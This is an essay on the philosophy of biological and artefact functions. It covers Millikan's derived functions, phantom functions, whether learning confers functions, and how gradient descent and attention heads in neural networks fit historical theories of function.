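### A brake that hasn't worked yet

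Christopher Robin's train brake, which works with "a string sort of thing", has never stopped a train. It has no successful ancestors, so it can't have a direct proper function. Its present use doesn't explain its function either, because it isn't stopping anything. If we say that he is using it *as* a brake, we are appealing to what he intends.

Millikan says that the brake has a derived proper function, which it gets from whatever produced it. The human capacity to form intentions presumably survived because people often enough brought about what they intended, so on her view an intention has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment. Christopher Robin's intention has the function of producing a brake and thereby stopping the train. The brake inherits the function of stopping the train, just as the chameleon's brown colour inherits the function of hiding it. This answer still depends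 on history, but the history is of intending rather than of brakes.

Millikan's account may seem to give new inventions too many functions. If the inventor of the zip hoped that it would make him rich, then making him rich was a derived function of the first zip. Millikan can accept this, because a thing can have several functions and not all of them pass to its copies. Later zips are for fastening clothes because earlier zips fastened clothes, whether or not the inventor got rich.

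The philosopher Beth Preston accepts Millikan's account of direct functions but rejects derived functions, and holds that a new prototype has no proper function. As MacIntyre reports, she thinks theories based on intention treat designers as if they could not be wrong about what their creations are for. Play-Doh began as a putty for cleaning wallpaper and later became a children's toy. Similarly, Artiga points out that Spencer Silver was trying to develop a very strong adhesive when he made the weak one used on Post-it notes.

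These examples show that a designer's intention doesn't fix a function permanently, but they leave open whether it can provide one at the start. Before any child played with the putty, a lump that left the wallpaper dirty had failed at something, and the natural explanation is that it was for cleaning wallpaper. Preston could reply that only the inventor had a purpose, so the failure was his and not the putty's. This is consistent, but it is less convincing for things that work for years without being copied. MacIntyre's example of something never copied is the International Space Station. Many of its parts, such as its pumps, belong to long lines of successful ancestors, but the station as a whole doesn't. Preston can say that it functions as a laboratory in Cummins's sense, but if it became uninhabitable, she couldn't say that the station itself no longer did what it was for.

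### Plans for using things

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, two Dutch philosophers of technology, argue that history alone can't explain the functions of new designs. In Houkes and Vermaas (2010), *Technical Functions*, they set four requirements for a theory of artefacts:

1. It should distinguish an artefact's few lasting proper functions from its passing, accidental ones.
2. It should allow for malfunction.
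3. It should require some support for the claim that an artefact has a function, even if the artefact is broken.
4. It should give new kinds of artefact the functions that they intuitively have.

Theories based only on copying fail the fourth requirement. Houkes and Vermaas therefore start from the use plan, a series of actions by which someone can use an object to achieve a goal. Their ICE theory is named after its three ingredients. *I* is for intention, because designers develop a use plan and intend others to follow it. *C* is for causal role, because designers need good reason to believe that the object has a physical capacity that helps the plan work. *E* is for evolution, because designers pass the plan on to users, who pass it on to one another.

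On this theory, if Christopher Robin has no good reason to think that string can stop a train, nobody is justified in saying that stopping trains is his brake's function. Millikan's theory doesn't require any such reason, and her answer seems better here, because a foolish invention is still for something. In 2013, newspapers reported that Ali Razeghi had built a time machine. Artiga notes that they generally questioned whether it could work, not whether it was *for* bringing the future to the present. However, Houkes and Vermaas want to know when people are justified in ascribing a function, and an engineer has good reason to ask for evidence before telling customers what a device does.

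In *Of marigold beer*, Preston (2003) replies that an earlier version of their theory fails their first requirement, to distinguish proper from accidental functions. She suspects that no theory can meet all four requirements, and recommends giving up the one about new designs. This would preserve what she sees as the social side of an artefact's function, which doesn't depend on any one person's plans.

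### A shoe for a hammer

The distinction between proper and accidental functions matters most when people use tools for something new. A woman without a hammer may knock in a nail with the heel of her shoe. On Neander's account, the heel immediately acquires the function of driving nails, because she has selected it for that effect. But if the heel snaps at the first blow, few people would call it a defective hammer.

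Houkes and Vermaas can't separate proper from improper use just by ranking designers above users, because they count inventive users as designers. By their account, Alexander Graham Bell developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, later engineers adapted it for general communication, and some parents now use a phone to listen to a sleeping child. All of them count as designers. Houkes and Vermaas therefore appeal to what a community accepts. Prisoners who knot bedsheets into a rope are following a rational plan, but they are using the sheets improperly. MacIntyre objects that a prisoner who escapes with a ladder would then be using the ladder improperly too, although he is only climbing it.

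Millikan's definition gives a better reason for treating makers and users differently. A derived function passes from a producer to its product, and the woman didn't produce the shoe. She produced an action, hitting the nail with the shoe, and that action has the function of driving the nail in. If the nail bends, her attempt has failed, but there may be nothing wrong with the shoe.

A borrowed use can become a proper function through copying. In Preston's example, plates are for serving food, but people also put them under potted plants to catch water, which is not what plates are for. If potteries began to make more plates because gardeners were buying them for this use, catching water would become one of the plates' proper functions. Something like this has happened to pipe cleaners, which many children know only as a craft material. As with the pale moths, the new function need not have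 begun on an exact date.

Preston also argues that makers' intentions have a history. People intend to make plates because they grew up in a culture that has plates, and only someone who knows both plates and potted plants will think of putting a plate under a plant. This is true of most manufacturing, and it explains why designers' purposes are usually similar. Intentions may still contribute something, since a mechanism that depends on its own past can affect what happens next, as when a chameleon's colouring mechanism, also a product of history, gives the skin a new pattern.

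### Charms and useless medicines

The nazar is an eye-shaped amulet that people in many countries wear or hang up to protect themselves from the evil eye. Assuming there is no evil eye, no nazar has ever protected anyone from it. Preston calls the function of such an object a phantom function, because people keep making the object for an effect it can't have. Fertility talismans and many useless medicines seem to have phantom functions too.

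Phantom functions are a more serious problem for the historical account than prototypes. It is not very strange to say that an unsuccessful prototype has no function yet, but amulets have had centuries to acquire one. They also have a long line of ancestors that people copied for a reason, but none of those ancestors did what it was supposed to do.

A medicine can appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose that healers have prescribed a herb for colds for three hundred years, although patients who take it recover no more often than those who don't. The healers see their patients recover and credit the herb. They keep growing it because they *believe* it cures colds, not because it has cured any. Curing colds therefore fails Millikan's second clause as well as her first.

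In other cases, only part of the function is a phantom. Devices that electrocute flying insects do kill them, but Preston cites evidence that they do little to reduce the number of mosquitoes nearby, and may even increase it. Killing insects can therefore be their direct proper function, while keeping mosquitoes away is a phantom function.

A historical theorist could look for a real effect of amulets, such as reassurance. If amulets make their wearers feel safer, and people keep making them partly for that reason, then reassurance is one of their functions. It can't be the only one, because a man who felt safe in his amulet until disaster struck would say that it had failed him, even though it had reassured him.

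Derived functions provide a better answer. A craftsman who makes a nazar to keep off the evil eye has an intention whose function is to produce that protection, and the nazar inherits that function even though the protection is impossible. Similarly, a rat that avoids harmless soap has a state whose function is to protect it from poison. Millikan introduced derived functions to cover things with no successful ancestors, so this use of them is not *ad hoc*.

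The answer is less convincing when the maker doesn't intend the product to do what he sells it for. Suppose that a factory owner presses chalk into tablets and sells them as a cure for malaria, knowing that they are useless. He intends them only to make money, so that is the derived function they get from him. Yet a patient who took them could rightly complain that they didn't do what they were supposed to. The complaint may be about the label rather than the tablets' function. Schwartz observes that an advertiser's promises and the understanding of ordinary buyers help to set the standard for a manufactured product. The owner promised a cure, and the tablets don't provide one. This seems enough to explain the complaint, but it means that some of the standards by which we judge artefacts don't come from their functions in Millikan's sense.

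Preston can't use derived functions, since she rejects them. In her later work she proposes a criterion on which phantom functions can be proper functions after all. She recognises that this raises the more general problem of how an account based on copying can do without successful performance. In *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, Holm (2017) argues that her criterion can't explain why proper functions set a standard, and that it is inconsistent with her account of how copies of a new prototype acquire their functions. Her criterion does seem to leave the standard unexplained. A diseased heart falls short of what earlier hearts did, but a new amulet can't fall short in this way, because no earlier amulet did anything against the evil eye.

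Not everyone thinks that the historical account must also appeal to intentions. Parsons (2019), in *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, defends the view that an artefact's proper function is the effect that explains why people copied earlier ones. He argues that this view can handle phantom functions, such as that of feng shui mirrors, which people use to deflect a supposed energy called qi.

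Artiga combines intention and copying. On his theory, an effect F is a paradigm case of an artefact's function if and only if:

1. The artefact belongs to a type that people have reproduced partly because its members did F.
2. Someone with control over the artefact designs it, produces it or intends to use it to do F.

The second condition mentions control because otherwise a man could give the Eiffel Tower the function of being a bird's nest just by thinking about it in his living room. An effect that meets only one condition is a marginal case of a function. Driving nails meets both conditions, an amulet's protection meets only the second, and a totem pole's effect on the group meets only the first.

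Artiga supports this by observing that marginal functions explain less. We can predict much about the shape and material of umbrellas from knowing that they are for keeping off rain, but hardly anything about how an amulet is made from knowing that it is for keeping off the evil eye. This useful observation fits the historical account well, since only real effects can shape a design by succeeding. But Artiga also claims to have found a single property that all artefact functions share, which is hard to accept when an amulet and a totem pole can both have functions without meeting any condition in common. Millikan also has two kinds of function, direct and derived, but she can at least trace both to past success, either of the artefact's ancestors or of the human capacity to form and carry out intentions.

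### How people classify artefacts

A pen used to stir coffee is still a pen, and it is still for writing. German, Truxaw and Defeyter (2007) describe the usual way of testing this intuition. Participants hear a short story about an object that its maker intended for one purpose and someone else now uses for another, and they say what the object is or what it is for. Adults generally answer according to what the maker intended.

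The results for children are less consistent. In some experiments, children chose the maker's function from the age of four. In others, such as those Adele Matan and Susan Carey published in 2001, six-year-olds chose it but younger children showed no clear preference. Yet Susan Gelman and Paul Bloom found in 2000 that even three-year-olds considered how an object came about when naming it. They were more likely to use the name of an artefact, such as "knife", if told that someone had made the object on purpose, and more likely to name its material if told that it came about by accident.

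Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) used novel artefacts whose names participants couldn't already know. They ran one experiment on the objects' functions and another on their categories. In the first, they randomly assigned 40 adults, 40 six-year-olds and 40 four-year-olds to a condition with either conventional or idiosyncratic functions. In every condition of both experiments, the adults went by the designer's intention rather than current use.

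Kelemen and Carey (2007) explain such judgements by the design stance, a term they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Adults think of an artefact as something a designer made for a function, and they use that intended function to explain its other properties. This would account for the pen, since its ink and nib make sense if it was meant for writing but not for stirring.

The experiments count against the idea that present use determines an artefact's function, at least as a description of how adults think. They are less useful for deciding whether intention or a history of copying determines function, because a familiar object such as a pen was designed for the same purpose that it has been copied for. New objects have no history of copying, so Defeyter and colleagues' results suggest that adults don't require one. This is a problem for Preston if she wants to describe the ordinary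 concept. Millikan's theory fits the results, because a new object can get a derived function from its designer. A cleaner test of the historical account would describe an object that its inventor meant for one purpose but that factories have copied for a century because it serves another.

### Whether a copy of a program can malfunction

Artefacts of the same design vary. Schwartz imagines that new printers of one model print between eight and twelve pages a minute. The manufacturer's specifications, advertisements and buyers' expectations determine which of these speeds are normal. A cheap, slow printer can be in perfect working order, but one that prints only two pages a minute when others of its model print much faster is probably faulty.

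Copies of a program don't vary in this way. In *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero distinguish two kinds of malfunction. An artefact *dysfunctions* if it sometimes doesn't, or never can, do what it is supposed to do. It *misfunctions* if it may do what it is supposed to do but also has unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that software can misfunction in a limited sense but can't dysfunction. A simplified version of their reasoning is:

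1. An artefact dysfunctions only if it falls short of its own design.
2. Every copy of a program contains the same instructions, so each copy does exactly what the design specifies.
3. If the program gives the wrong result, the fault is in the design, or in the machine that runs it, and not in the copy.
4. So a copy of a program can't dysfunction.

Suppose an accounting program charges tax twice whenever an invoice has a second page. Every copy will make the same mistake, so reinstalling the program won't help. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero are right that this differs from a printer with a worn roller, which the owner could replace with a better one of the same design. However, a standard can come from the programmer's purpose as well as from the design. The programmer intended the program to calculate tax correctly, so on Millikan's account it has that derived function, and it fails because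 of something in the program itself. Similarly, if every car of a certain model has brakes that fail in the rain because of an error in the drawings, we call the brakes defective even though they match the drawings. Baker (2009) holds in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* that any technical artefact may malfunction, because each has an intended function that it can fail to carry out.

The second step also assumes that copying is perfect. A damaged download of a ten-megabyte program may have one wrong bit out of about 80 million. If a program is just an exact sequence of instructions, the damaged file is a different program. Most people would call it a bad copy of the one they wanted, and Millikan's rule for membership supports this view. The file came from the original by a process close to the Normal one, so it belongs to the same family, just as a cookbook with a smudged page does. It can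 therefore fall short of what the other copies do.

A program can also fail because its surroundings have changed. Many early programs stored only the last two digits of the year. To work out the age of someone born in 1960, such a program subtracted 60 from the last two digits of the current year, which correctly gave 39 in 1999 but gave −60 in 2000. Its past successes had depended on both dates being in the same century, so on the historical account a Normal condition was now missing. The program had been defective from the beginning if the programmer intended it to work after 1999, but if the programmer expected it to be replaced by then, the fault lay in its owners' continuing to use it.

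### Whether artefacts have interests

John Basl and Ronald Sandler's *The Good of Non-Sentient Entities* (2013) is about organisms that engineers design and build. It argues that an organism without feelings has a good of its own because natural selection has given its parts and processes functions. What helps the organism perform those functions is good for it, and what prevents this is bad for it. Drought is bad for an oak, which presumably feels nothing, because it stops the leaves and roots from doing what they are for.

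Basl and Sandler found no reason to deny that synthetic organisms have a good of the same kind. They accepted that their explanation also applies to ordinary artefacts, since people select and copy tools for what they do. If selection is enough to give something a good, rust is bad *for* a can opener, and not just for whoever wants to open a can. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl used this consequence to argue against the view that every living thing matters morally. If oaks have interests in this sense, so do can openers. But nobody owes a can opener anything for its own sake, so having such interests isn't enough to matter morally.

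Others deny that such things have interests. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things before it can have any interests. A boy who kicks a stone along the road does not act against the stone's interests, because nothing he does could affect its welfare. On this view, "oil is good for the engine" means only that oil helps the engine run, and "water is good for the oak" has a similar meaning.

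Singer's view is easier to accept for artefacts than for oaks, because talk of what is good for a tool often sounds odd when taken literally. A match performs its function by burning up. If its interests followed from its function, being struck would be in its interest and staying in the box would not. Basl and Sandler could reply that a thing's good need not include its survival, since some salmon die from breeding. But the match's good would then consist only in lighting things for people, and a person who leaves it in the box has done it no wrong.

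## Whether learning and training confer functions

A match gets its function from the people who make matches, but a bird's habits have no maker, and some are too new to be inherited. For example, a bird that has never seen a red pellet can learn to peck at red pellets and ignore other things. If the function of this habit is to get food, learning must be able to give things functions, and perhaps training a computer system can too.

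### The bird and the red pellets

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning can recruit an internal state, putting it in control of some behaviour because of what it indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the idea with the example of the bird. Before the bird learns anything, its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. The bird explores, pecks at some red pellets and finds them palatable. A connection then forms, so that the visual state causes pecking. Dretske's account has three conditions:

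1. Internal states of type R are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce behaviour of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

For the bird, R is the visual state, E is the presence of red pellets, and B is pecking. The third condition matters most because it excludes accidental connections between the state and the behaviour. If a fault in the bird's brain had connected the two, the bird would peck at red pellets just as reliably, but what the state indicates would not explain the connection.

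Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets these conditions too. AlexNet is a neural network, a program made of many simple units. Its *weights* are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each of 1,000 categories. A procedure then compares this output with the correct label and adjusts the weights. Some pattern of activity comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training tends to preserve the weights through which that pattern leads to the answer "panda".

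Dretske meant his conditions to pick out agents, and Butlin objects that AlexNet meets them without being an agent. This objection doesn't count against using them as conditions for having a function, since a heart has a function without being an agent. But the conditions don't explain why recruitment should set a standard that the bird's visual state can later fail to meet. Historical theorists have two explanations.

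### Lasting longer than a rival

In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) defends a version of the historical account in which "differential retention" is enough for a function, even without copying, as when some members of a population outlast others because of what they do.

Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate how learning can confer a function with the example of a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of the rat's neurons tends to respond to red things and another to blue things. Each has a synapse, or junction, with a third neuron that causes the rat to feed. The first synapse is active when the rat approaches something red and gets food, and the second is active when it tries something blue and gets nothing. If the brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second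 because of these results, the first acquires the function of causing feeding.

The example is deliberately simple, but Garson and Papineau think brains may work roughly like this. An unexpected reward makes certain midbrain neurons release dopamine, which may strengthen whichever synapses took part in the rewarded behaviour. They add that the same reasoning applies to long pathways and groups of synapses.

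We could try to fit learning into Millikan's definition of proper function by treating synapses as things that reproduce, since a successful neuron sometimes forms new synapses. Garson and Papineau reject this because the new synapses aren't copies of the old ones, just as a woman's second child isn't a copy of her first, even if she had the second because the first brought her such joy.

If functions do not require copying, however, a theory may assign them to things that have none. Justine Kingsbury's example is a beach where the soft rocks wear away and the hard ones remain. The hard rocks last longer because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not the function of their hardness. Garson first replied that the rocks are not a population, because how fast one erodes does not affect the others. His critics then described rocks that do affect one another, such as rocks that collide as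 they roll down a mountain or grind together in a tumbler.

Garson has since narrowed his definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, with each member's use helping or hindering the others'. Animals around a pool of water meet this condition, but rocks in a tumbler don't, because they use nothing that other rocks need.

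He also points out that requiring copies does not exclude every unwanted case. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smooth bearings fall in more often, so eventually most bearings are smooth. They are copies, and their smoothness explains why there are so many of them, but few people would say that a bearing's smoothness is for falling into gaps. This is a difficulty for Millikan. But if a bearing in a gap keeps others out, the bearings compete for a common resource, and Garson's new definition seems to give their smoothness a function too.

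### Functions from the learning mechanism

Millikan can explain the bird's habit without changing her definition. Birds have a mechanism for learning from rewards because, in their ancestors, it produced habits that brought food and other benefits. The mechanism has the relational function of producing habits that suit the bird's surroundings, whatever those are. Where red pellets are good to eat, it has the adapted function of producing a habit of pecking at them. The habit then has the derived function of getting food, just as a rat's avoidance of soap has the derived function of protecting the rat from poison.

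Garson and Papineau note that Millikan offered a second option in 1984, when she suggested that behaviours can undergo a kind of differential reproduction. If each peck counts as a copy of earlier pecks that brought food, pecking at red pellets can also have a direct function.

A learned item nearly always has the same function under both theories. Garson and Papineau accept that all the familiar mechanisms of this kind, including learning from rewards and the adaptive immune system, evolved to produce useful traits. They object that it is arbitrary to give direct functions to the products of evolution and only derived functions to the products of learning.

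Garson and Papineau need derived functions too. A dog that repeatedly hears a bell before getting food comes to expect food when it hears the bell. The connection forms because the relevant neurons are active together, whether or not anything useful results, so no synapse is selected over others for its good effects. Garson and Papineau therefore say that the new connection gets its function from the conditioning mechanism. Needing derived functions makes their theory less economical than it first appears. Roloff adds that an item can have a derived function as soon as a suitable mechanism produces it. A rat may avoid a taste after a single illness, which leaves little time for selection among rival habits.

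The theories could disagree about Swampman. His brain arose by chance, so his ability to learn has no function to pass on. On Garson's theory, his synapses would still acquire functions once some had outlasted others because of what they did. Millikan could attribute functions only to things that count as copies, such as repeated behaviour.

### Learning that drugs have hijacked

The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg rejects Garson's theory because it lets learning and evolution set conflicting standards for the same part of the brain. Suppose a man's brain has strengthened certain connections because they led him to take cocaine. On Garson's theory, leading him to cocaine is now one of their functions. But the brain's reward system evolved to make people pursue things like food and sex, which he now neglects. The same activity therefore seems to be both a function and a dysfunction. Fagerberg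 thinks this is a good reason not to treat evolved and learned functions as a single kind.

Garson replies that a theory can allow conflicts without contradicting itself. A theory of how people form beliefs, for example, is not wrong just because it allows someone to hold conflicting beliefs. He also argues that the traditional theory allows conflicts. In water striders, selection among individuals may favour sexual aggression while selection among groups works against it. Millikan's account of the bee that dances at the wrong angle also involves a conflict.

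So conflict alone doesn't refute Garson, but it does mean that we can't just call the addicted brain "working" or "malfunctioning" without saying which history we have in mind. Millikan's theory makes it easier to say what has gone wrong, because the standard for a learned item comes from the mechanism that produced it.

Garson and Papineau think addiction shows that derived functions are not enough. Drugs such as cocaine, nicotine and alcohol make the brain release dopamine, and so strengthen synapses, without the benefit that normally comes first. Garson and Papineau call the result a "rogue" selection mechanism, an accidental by-product of the normal one. It favours whatever behaviour leads to dopamine release, so it gives the addict's behaviour the function of obtaining the drug. They argue that this can't be a derived function, because the normal mechanism's function is to produce behaviour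 that has led to real biological rewards.

Roloff replies that, on Millikan's definition, a mechanism only has to work in roughly the Normal way for its products to have derived functions. In addiction, only the cause of dopamine's release is abnormal. The dopamine still strengthens synapses as it always has, so the mechanism isn't even malfunctioning. If a product had to come about in a fully Normal way to have a derived function, false beliefs would not have the functions of beliefs either.

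This reply shows that drug-seeking can have a derived function, but it may not be the function that Garson and Papineau had in mind. On their account, when a rat presses a lever and receives cocaine, the behaviour has done what it is for. On Millikan's account, it has done at most part of what it is for, because the learning mechanism is for producing habits that benefit the animal. Millikan's description is better because it explains why getting the drug is not a complete success. The habit does persist because it leads to the drug, but the leak in Boorse's gas hose also persists because of its effects, and it has no function.

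### One step of gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the network's errors. A network with two weights is enough to show how it works.

Suppose the network has to classify things as edible or inedible. It receives two numbers, *r* and *b*. For a red thing, *r* is 1 and *b* is 0, and for a blue thing, *r* is 0 and *b* is 1. Its output is *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*b*, which should be 1 for anything edible and 0 for anything else. As in the rat's surroundings, red things are edible and blue things are not. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ both start at 0.4, so the network initially outputs 0.4 for everything.

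The *loss* measures how wrong the network is. If we add the squares of its two errors, the loss is (0.4 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

The *gradient* gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For *w*₁ it is 2(*w*₁ − 1), or −1.2, so raising this weight would reduce the loss. For *w*₂ it is 2*w*₂, or 0.8, so lowering this one would reduce it. The procedure multiplies each figure by a small number, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight:

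- *w*₁ becomes 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52.
- *w*₂ becomes 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32.

The loss is now 0.48² + 0.32², or about 0.33. After ten such steps, *w*₁ is about 0.94 and *w*₂ about 0.04. The network now responds to red things and barely responds to blue ones, much like the rat that kept one synapse and lost the other.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) regard training as a form of artificial selection in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. On their view, an arrangement of weights gets its function from the role it plays in reducing the loss, just as an evolved trait gets its function from its contribution to fitness. They accept that mutations are random while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss, but they doubt that this difference matters to theories based on function.

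*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) also describes gradient descent as selection. A large network's random initial weights supply a great variety of patterns, and training amplifies the useful ones and diminishes the rest. Unlike evolution, training doesn't then generate new variation on top of what it has built.

### How far the comparison with selection goes

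Butlin lists five elements that natural selection and learning from feedback share. He builds on Shea's view that both processes can stabilise a feature because of its effects. The last column of the table applies Butlin's list to the two-weight network.

| Element | Natural selection | Learning | The two-weight network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something whose features persist or change | A population, with its traits | A system, with its dispositions or weights | The network, with *w*₁ and *w*₂ |
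| An environment | The surroundings of the organisms | Whatever supplies inputs and feedback | The training examples and their labels |
| Inputs | The conditions that each generation faces | What the system receives | A red or a blue thing |
| Outputs | What the organisms' traits do | What the system does | A score for edibility |
| Feedback | How many offspring the organisms have | A reward, a correct answer or a similar signal | The errors, from which the procedure calculates the gradient |

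Butlin admits that the analogy isn't perfect. The largest difference is in the first row, because a population has many members at once and there is only one network. A network with a *w*₁ of 0.4 never competed for survival with another whose *w*₁ was 0.52. The calculation shows what a slightly different weight *would* do without anyone having to try it. Millikan's definition of a direct function requires actual ancestors that had the effect and actual things that lacked the relevant character, so the weights don't qualify.

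Garson's theory may do better, since it could treat the weights as the population. In the example they don't affect each other, because each responds to a different colour. But suppose that every edible thing were both red and round, and that *w*₂ responded to roundness. If *w*₁ had already grown to 1 and *w*₂ were 0, the network would make no error on edible things, so *w*₂ would not grow. The weights would be competing to correct the same error. It is a stretch to call an error a resource, but one weight's success would limit the other's growth in roughly the way that Garson's definition requires.

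Goldstein and Levinstein are right that randomness isn't essential. If soot had made mutations for dark wings more common, birds would still have eaten the pale moths, and there would still have been selection for dark wings. The important difference is that natural selection keeps variants that have already done well, whereas gradient descent makes a change that should help and keeps it whether or not it does. If we multiply the gradients by 1.1 instead of 0.1, *w*₁ jumps to 1.72 and *w*₂ falls to −0.48. The loss rises from 0.52 to about 0.75, but the procedure calculates the next step without undoing this one.

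Some training does involve selection in the ordinary sense. A developer may train twenty versions of a network, keep the one that performs best and copy it. But this selects among whole networks, and it doesn't explain why *w*₁ rose during the training of any one of them.

Butlin's five elements also seem to fit some things that have no functions. When rain flows down a hillside, the shape of the ground determines where it goes, and the flow wears some channels deeper while others fill with silt. The hillside's features persist or change because of how they affect the water's flow, but a channel isn't *for* carrying water. Butlin could answer that erosion, unlike learning, has no function of its own. He notes that real forms of learning do, because they come from natural selection or from design.

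But once we appeal to the function of the learning process, Millikan's derived functions can explain the rest. People designed gradient descent to reduce errors, and they keep using it because it has done so. In the example, the relational function of gradient descent is to make the network respond to whatever goes with being edible. Since red things are the edible ones, it has the adapted function of raising *w*₁, and the higher weight has the derived function of helping the network identify food. This doesn't require a population, random changes or a test after each step, just as a chameleon's skin doesn't try out several colours and keep the best one.

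Appealing to derived functions also gives a sensible result when the feedback is wrong. Suppose someone mixes up the labels, so that every blue thing is labelled edible and every red thing inedible. Training will now raise *w*₂ and lower *w*₁, and the loss will fall as before. If a weight's function were whatever the feedback favoured, *w*₂ would be performing its function when the network recommended a poisonous blue berry. But if its function comes from a procedure that people used to identify food, *w*₂ is failing, even though the procedure ran correctly. As in the case of the rat and the cocaine, an item can do what its training rewarded without doing what the training was for.

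### Measuring a weight's past contribution

Developers can in principle record every step of a neural network's training, whereas we usually have to guess how much an effect of hearts or wings contributed in the past.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced an early method for this, called loss change allocation. For each weight at each step, they multiply its gradient by the distance it moved:

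*A* = gradient × (new weight − old weight)

The result is negative if the weight's movement helped reduce the loss and positive if it pushed the loss up. Adding the results for all the weights gives approximately the total change in the loss. In the first step of the example, *w*₁ gets −1.2 × 0.12 = −0.144 and *w*₂ gets 0.8 × (−0.08) = −0.064. These add up to −0.208, but the loss fell by only 0.187, because the gradients shrank as the weights moved. Lan and colleagues correct for this by averaging the gradients at the beginning, middle and end of the step, with the middle one counting four times as much as each of the others. This changes the figures to −0.130 and −0.058, so *w*₁ gets about 69% of the credit.

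They used the method on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits or objects in photographs. On average, only 50% to 58% of the weights that had any effect at a given step helped. Even weights that helped overall hurt in almost half of the steps. One reason is that each step uses only a small sample of the training examples, so a change that suits the sample may be bad for the whole set.

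These results resemble the earlier cases in which selection favours a trait that often fails. A weight that reduces the loss by 0.01 in each of 51 steps and increases it by 0.01 in each of 49 still reduces it by 0.02 overall. Large contributions were also more common than in a bell curve, so a few steps could outweigh many others.

However, part of a network can be useful without receiving credit for a fall in the loss. If *w*₁ had started at exactly 1, it would never have moved and so would have received no credit, although the network would have depended on it to recognise red things. In one of the photograph networks, the first and last layers increased the loss over the whole of training, while every other layer reduced it. Yet the last layer was clearly useful, because it produced the network's answers. Lan and colleagues suspected that the two layers lagged slightly behind the rest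 and kept moving in directions that had just stopped being helpful.

A weight can also stay the same because it has no effect, as when it is connected to an always-blank pixel at the edge of the digit images. At the end of training, such a weight and a well-adjusted one may both have a gradient of zero. Only the well-adjusted weight has settled at its value because of what it does, so a historical theorist needs the record of training to tell them apart.

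*ROOTS* (2026) uses a more recent measure to decide where to add units to a growing network. It measures how much a group of weights contributed to a fall in the loss, given that the other weights might have changed differently to compensate for its absence. This is closer to what a theory of function needs, because a response that would have made no difference to the outcome deserves no credit. The exact calculation takes too much computation for large networks, so in practice the method uses a simpler version in which the other weights can't change direction to compensate. Past contribution doesn't by itself show what additional units of the same kind would contribute, so to decide where to grow the network, *ROOTS* also assumes that new units will eventually be interchangeable with old ones.

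### Attention heads that are mostly inactive

Some parts of a language model seem to matter only occasionally. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier words in a text to the one the model is processing. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a head in the model Llama 2 that is mostly inactive on Wikipedia articles but active on computer code. Setting its output to zero made the model noticeably worse at predicting code and hardly any worse on Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero and colleagues, 2025) discusses a head in another model, Gemma, that responds strongly just after an apostrophe. Otherwise the head attends to the marker at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing to the model's calculation.

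Neither paper is about proper functions, so applying the historical account to these heads is an interpretation, though a natural one. Suppose that code makes up 2% of the training text, and that a head reduces the loss by 0.5 per word of code but increases it by 0.001 per word of other text. On average, the head reduces the loss by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.009 per word. Training could therefore preserve what the head does with code even though code is rare, so counting how often a head is active would be a poor way to find out what it is for.

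An inactive head is more like an infant's response to very cold water, which isn't needed until the infant falls in, than like a sperm that fails to reach an egg. Guo and colleagues' experiment, which switches off the head, shows what it contributes to the finished model but doesn't establish its history. To show that training shaped the head *because* it helped with code, they would also need to follow it through training and see whether its effect on code explains how its weights changed.

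## What a language model's internal states were selected to do

Even a complete record of an attention head's training might not settle what the head is for. Suppose a head improved a model's predictions of code by responding to curly brackets. The record would be consistent with the head being for detecting code or for detecting curly brackets. Philosophers have argued about the same problem in animals since the 1980s, usually with a frog as the example.

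### Flies and small dark things

A frog shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving that it sees. Around a pond most such things are flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The brain state that triggers the snap misrepresents the pellet if its function is to signal flies, but the state is accurate and the frog merely unlucky if its function is to signal small, dark, moving things.

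Fodor argued that facts about natural selection can't settle which of these descriptions is correct, because both fit every snap that fed the frog's ancestors. If what a state represents depends on its function, the frog's signal has no definite meaning, which is known as the indeterminacy problem.

The usual reply is that there was selection for only one of the two properties, as there was for the heart's pumping and not for its thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this isn't enough, because ancestral frogs got food *by* responding to small, dark, moving things, so neither the response nor the meal was a side effect. A heart can have a series of functions without any problem, but whether the frog's signal misrepresents the pellet depends on which function in the series we use to interpret it.

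Millikan answers by looking at whatever uses the signal, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the system that catches prey. When that system fed the frog's ancestors, there was food where they snapped, so on her account the signal represents frog food and misrepresents the pellet. Critics object that this makes the content too specific. An infected fly or a nearby crow could have killed the frog, so the signal might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

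Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents a place with fewer snorf, and she accepts this. Pietroski replies that these kimu would also eagerly approach a red flag in a crowd of snorf.

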